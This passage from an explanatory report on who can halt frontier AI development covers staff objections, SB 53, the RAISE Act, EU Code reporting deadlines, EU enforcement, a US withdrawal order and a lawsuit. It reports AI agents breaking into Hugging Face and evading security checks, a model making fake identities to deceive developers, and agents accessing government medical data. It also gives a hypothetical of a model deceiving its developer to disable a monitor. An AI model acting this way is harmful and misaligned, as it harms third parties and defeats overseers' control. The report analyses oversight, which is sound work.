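Whether to leave also depends on the employee's job. When a pretraining researcher like Coxon leaves, the company loses someone who was making its models more capable. Someone like Robinson, who documented the models' risks, may be replaced by a person less willing to object. The case for staying is strongest for people who investigate alarms or can stop a training run, provided they are free to use that authority.

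Staying has its own risks. "What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?", published in the newsletter *Platformer* in 2024, describes a pattern in which companies set up safety teams, gradually lose interest in funding them, and break them up after members speak out. People who stay in the hope of influencing a future decision may no longer have a team by the time that decision is made.

Some employees still have influence after they leave. Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, probably has more power to stop a release than he had as an employee, though few people who resign will get that authority.

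### Has any of this changed a decision?

The clearest successes have been in how labs treat employees. Protests in 2024 led OpenAI to release former staff from their promises not to criticise it. Outside pressure may also have improved its reporting policy. AIWI and a group of experts assessed the 2024 version and sent OpenAI their findings. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI calls the revised version the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company.

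There is much less evidence that employees have stopped a model. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra's release five days before Robinson's essay appeared and attributed the decision to test results. Anthropic announced its training delay six days after the Axios report, but a delay of that size was probably already under discussion, and nobody has shown that staff concerns caused it. The three dismissed researchers write that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. According to Constantin, Altman has since backed Amodei's call for the industry to slow down, but it isn't clear whether the petition influenced him.

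Successful appeals may be common but unseen by the public. If the engineer persuades the manager to have the team repeat the tests and the launch slips by a week, no journalist hears about it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish how many safety concerns its staff report or how often a report changes a decision. SB 53 will fill a small part of this gap by requiring California's attorney general, from 2027, to publish a yearly summary of the reports the office receives from covered employees.

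## Can anyone outside the company order a stop?

Governments can order a company to take a model off the market, but none appears to have a standing power to halt training. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Since August, the European Commission has been able to restrict a model in the EU. A court might go further, and a lawsuit filed in California in November seeks a halt to development.

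Most outside authorities hold powers weaker than ordering a stop. Some only receive incident reports. Others can also demand documents and test models, or fine a company that breaks the rules.

| Authority | Right to be told | Power to inspect | Power to penalise | Power to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Incidents; risks from internal use | None in SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | None in SB 53 |
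| New York, from January 2027 | Incidents; risks from internal use | None stated | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | None stated |
| European Commission | Serious incidents | Documents, tests, access to models | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |
| US federal government | Early access to models, if the company agrees | Tests during early access | Penalties for breaking export controls | Export controls, as in June 2026 |
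| A California court | Evidence in a lawsuit | Can order disclosure | Depends on the law | Can order a halt if the law supports one |

### What starts the reporting clock

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define critical safety incidents in similar terms, but their reporting deadlines start at different points. The law firm Wiley explains New York's rules in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The deadlines in the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice apply once a company has established, or has good reason to suspect, that its model caused the incident.

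| Rules | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days |
| RAISE Act | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable agency |
| EU Code | Learning of the model's role in serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
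| EU Code | Learning of its role in a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code | Learning of its role in a death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Learning of its role in serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 an engineer notices that a model may have deceived its developer to disable a monitor. By 3 March the team has enough evidence for a reasonable belief that this is a critical safety incident, but managers don't formally conclude this until 12 March. The company must report to New York by 6 March. SB 53 doesn't define "discovering", so the company could argue that it discovered the incident on 12 March and that its California deadline is 27 March rather than 18 March. A company therefore has less to gain under New York's rule by delaying its conclusion.

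In California, an incident report needs only the date, a short description of the event, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, lists the same four items for New York. California exempts these reports from its public records law. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary without company names, so the public may never learn which lab had an incident.

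Many serious events also fall outside the definition of a critical safety incident. AGORA's copy of SB 53 lists four kinds. Two require death or injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

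The Hugging Face breach killed nobody, so it would probably have to qualify under the fourth definition. The agents evaded automated security checks at both companies, as The Next Web reported, and ExploitGym tests hacking rather than deception of the developer. But OpenAI could argue that slipping past a security filter isn't deception, or that the risk of catastrophe hadn't materially increased. The EU Code fits the event better because it lists cybersecurity breaches separately. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its models with the break-in, so a five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July, if the EU rules applied at all.

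Both state laws also cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If better algorithms make a dangerous model possible with less computing power, its developer may not have to file a report. California's Department of Technology must review the definition every year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend a change.

### The EU Code's rule on going ahead

Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes this rule and notes that the Code applies it throughout a model's life. If the risks aren't acceptable, the company must reduce them before proceeding, which may mean withholding or recalling the model. This is formally a duty to stop, but the company sets the criteria for acceptable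 risk and decides whether it has met them. xAI's framework contains a similar promise.

The Code also expects signatories to assign four kinds of responsibility:

- a board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages risk;
- executives own particular risks, including the response to incidents;
- another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work without also running research or product development;
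- internal or external auditors check whether the arrangements work.

Campos and colleagues propose a similar scheme. It would separate the people who build a model from those who monitor its risks, but it wouldn't give the risk officer a veto.

Signatories to the Code must give the Commission their full frameworks but may publish only summaries, so the Commission may know which office decides at Google DeepMind even though the public doesn't. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole Code, and Elon Musk's company signed only the safety chapter. Meta hasn't signed, but the AI Act still requires it to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

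### What the Commission can do

The Next Web reported that since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, request access to models and evaluate them. The Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to Fortune (2026).

Suppose the AI Office suspects that a model on sale in the EU can help criminals break into hospital networks. It can ask for the company's test results and then run its own tests. If these confirm the danger, Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request that the company strengthen the model's protections, or restrict, withdraw or recall it. Although the Act calls these requests, the Commission can fine a company that ignores one.

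The maximum EU fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could therefore owe €900 million. If it put the chance of that fine at one in five, the expected cost would be €180 million. At the same odds, California's maximum penalty of $1 million for a single violation would have an expected cost of $200,000. If halting a training run would cost $50 million, the California penalty would give the company little financial reason to halt, though a public case could also damage its reputation.

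An EU withdrawal would also leave the company free to sell, train and use the model elsewhere.

### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first regulatory move under the Act was to send information requests to more than 30 AI companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of July (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Anthropic had just disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

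*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but that the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission's questions to leading developers cover outside evaluation, monitoring and security, including whether models run in environments they can't escape.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Opening an investigation wouldn't by itself stop a model, and even a December start would come about five months after the Hugging Face breach.

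### Does EU law reach a model that nobody outside can use?

The investigations may depend on whether the AI Act covers what happened. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question in October. Some lawyers say the Act's research exemption covers testing, Constantin reported. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

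The companies have a good argument that the EU AI Act does not cover a model before its release. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market or into service. The duties for general-purpose models start when the model reaches the market, and the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face never reached it.

Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the exemption is narrower than it looks. The argument has three steps:

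1. Under the Act, "putting into service" includes supplying an AI system for the provider's own use in the EU.
2. When a company builds its own model into such a system, the Act's introductory text treats the model as being on the market. An example would be a coding agent that staff use every day.
3. A separate exemption for science covers only models that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. A general-purpose model that also helps to build products would not qualify.

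On this reading, the Act covers much internal deployment but not the tests that precede it. However, the same introductory text excludes purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. US companies may also fall outside the Act if they use their newest models mainly in American offices. Pistillo considers other ways the Act could apply, such as when a system's output is used in the EU, but accepts that the question remains open.

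The research model was still being tested when it attacked Hugging Face, so even Pistillo's reading probably wouldn't cover it. The other model in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to customers. If OpenAI offered it in the EU, the company had a duty to assess and reduce its risks there, which may give the Commission a stronger case.

If internal models fall outside the Act, a company could keep its most dangerous model for its own staff and avoid EU oversight of it. SB 53 covers internal use, but only by requiring reports. An amended draft of SB 53 addressed whether developers could technically shut a model down, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The enacted law has no such provision.

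### The American withdrawal order

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). This appears to be the only time a government has made a leading developer withdraw its best models.

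Export controls let the department require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals. They can disrupt a release because a model available online usually has users in many countries. They are poorly suited to halting a dangerous training run in California because the technology may not leave the country.

An executive order that month also called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Officials could use that time to test a model and raise objections. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement, so a company can in principle refuse access or release the model despite an objection.

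In practice, a company may find it hard to refuse a government request. The government asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI did. A company that has seen Anthropic lose two models for 19 days has reason to fear the consequences of refusing. Lawfare calls the result a de facto licensing system. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the government has gained some real authority over releases without the formal right to approve them.

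In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The public therefore can't tell which official makes these requests, what evidence a request requires, or how a company can appeal.

### A lawsuit to halt development

On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

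A judge could in principle order all five companies to stop at once, so none could use the others as an excuse to continue. The order could also cover training, which a market withdrawal doesn't cover.

The plaintiffs face serious obstacles. Under California's unfair competition law, a private plaintiff normally has to show that it lost money or property because of the practice it is challenging, which is difficult when the main harm is a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The leaders' warnings are evidence that they believe the technology is dangerous, but the plaintiffs must also show that developing it is unlawful or unfair.

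If the plaintiffs won, the judge would have to define which models were too advanced and what evidence would let work resume. Developers outside the case could keep working. No court appears to have ordered a halt by early December.

### Why not leave the decision to the company?

Jackson (2026) argued in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI was probably right to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra but shouldn't have been the one to decide. Companies profit from selling the best model, and competitors may take advantage of any delay. Jackson also doubted that OpenAI could contain its models or would disclose its failures promptly. OpenAI's agents had accessed Australian government medical data, and the company apparently didn't tell officials for weeks.

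A company also bears the full cost of a pause but only part of the harm it prevents. The earlier rule for pausing, that the chance of harm *p* should exceed the cost *C* divided by the harm *H*, counts harm to everyone. If the company would bear only a share *s* of the harm, a pause pays for the company only when

*p* > *C*/(*s* × *H*).

If a pause costs $1 million and the harm would be $500 million, as before, a company that would bear 5% of the harm gains from pausing only when the chance of harm is above 4%, rather than the 0.2% that would apply if it bore all of it. If the pause costs $50 million, the company never gains, because its share of the harm would be only $25 million. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that executives sometimes care about more than money, but an outside authority wouldn't have to rely on that.

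An outside authority could also stop every developer in its territory under the same rule. This would partly answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, which is that the least careful developers would set the pace.

### Speed, expertise and political misuse

Governments are too slow to contain an agent that is already attacking other computers. The agents at Hugging Face gained administrator access in under 13 hours, while even New York's report isn't due for 72 hours. But an agency could leave the first hours to the company's staff and decide later whether work may restart, as the NRC sometimes does with reactors. Governments have more time to stop a release. Four weeks passed between OpenAI's warning about Astra and a launch, about as long as the early-access period in the US framework.

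Lack of expertise is a more serious problem. Soares reported that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 34 on its regulation and compliance team and 38 on its AI safety team. The Commission wants to add 38 people, subject to the 2027 budget. An agency that can't interpret the evidence has to rely on the company's account and may block harmless models or approve dangerous ones.

Government researchers can still find important problems. In September, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, according to Jackson. It had also created fake identities to deceive software developers. The institute published this 25 days after the model's release began, too late to inform the original launch decision. An agency could also require the company to prove that a model is safe enough.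 The agency's staff would then need to judge the company's argument but not repeat every test.

The strongest objection may be that a government able to withdraw a model could use that power for political ends, such as punishing a critic or helping a favoured competitor. The June order doesn't prove that this has happened, but the secrecy around the early-access framework would make abuse hard to detect.

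Political pressure can also prevent a justified stop. Soares reported that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". A government may want a dangerous model for its own use. SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

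Clear limits on the power to order a stop would reduce the risk of misuse. A law could let an agency delay a release for 30 days on published grounds, require a judge's approval for any extension, and apply the same criteria to every developer. Some evidence would have to stay secret, since a detailed account of a model's hacking ability could help attackers, but a judge could examine it in private. The same limits could apply to an order to pause training, though the agency would first need to know that a dangerous run was under way.
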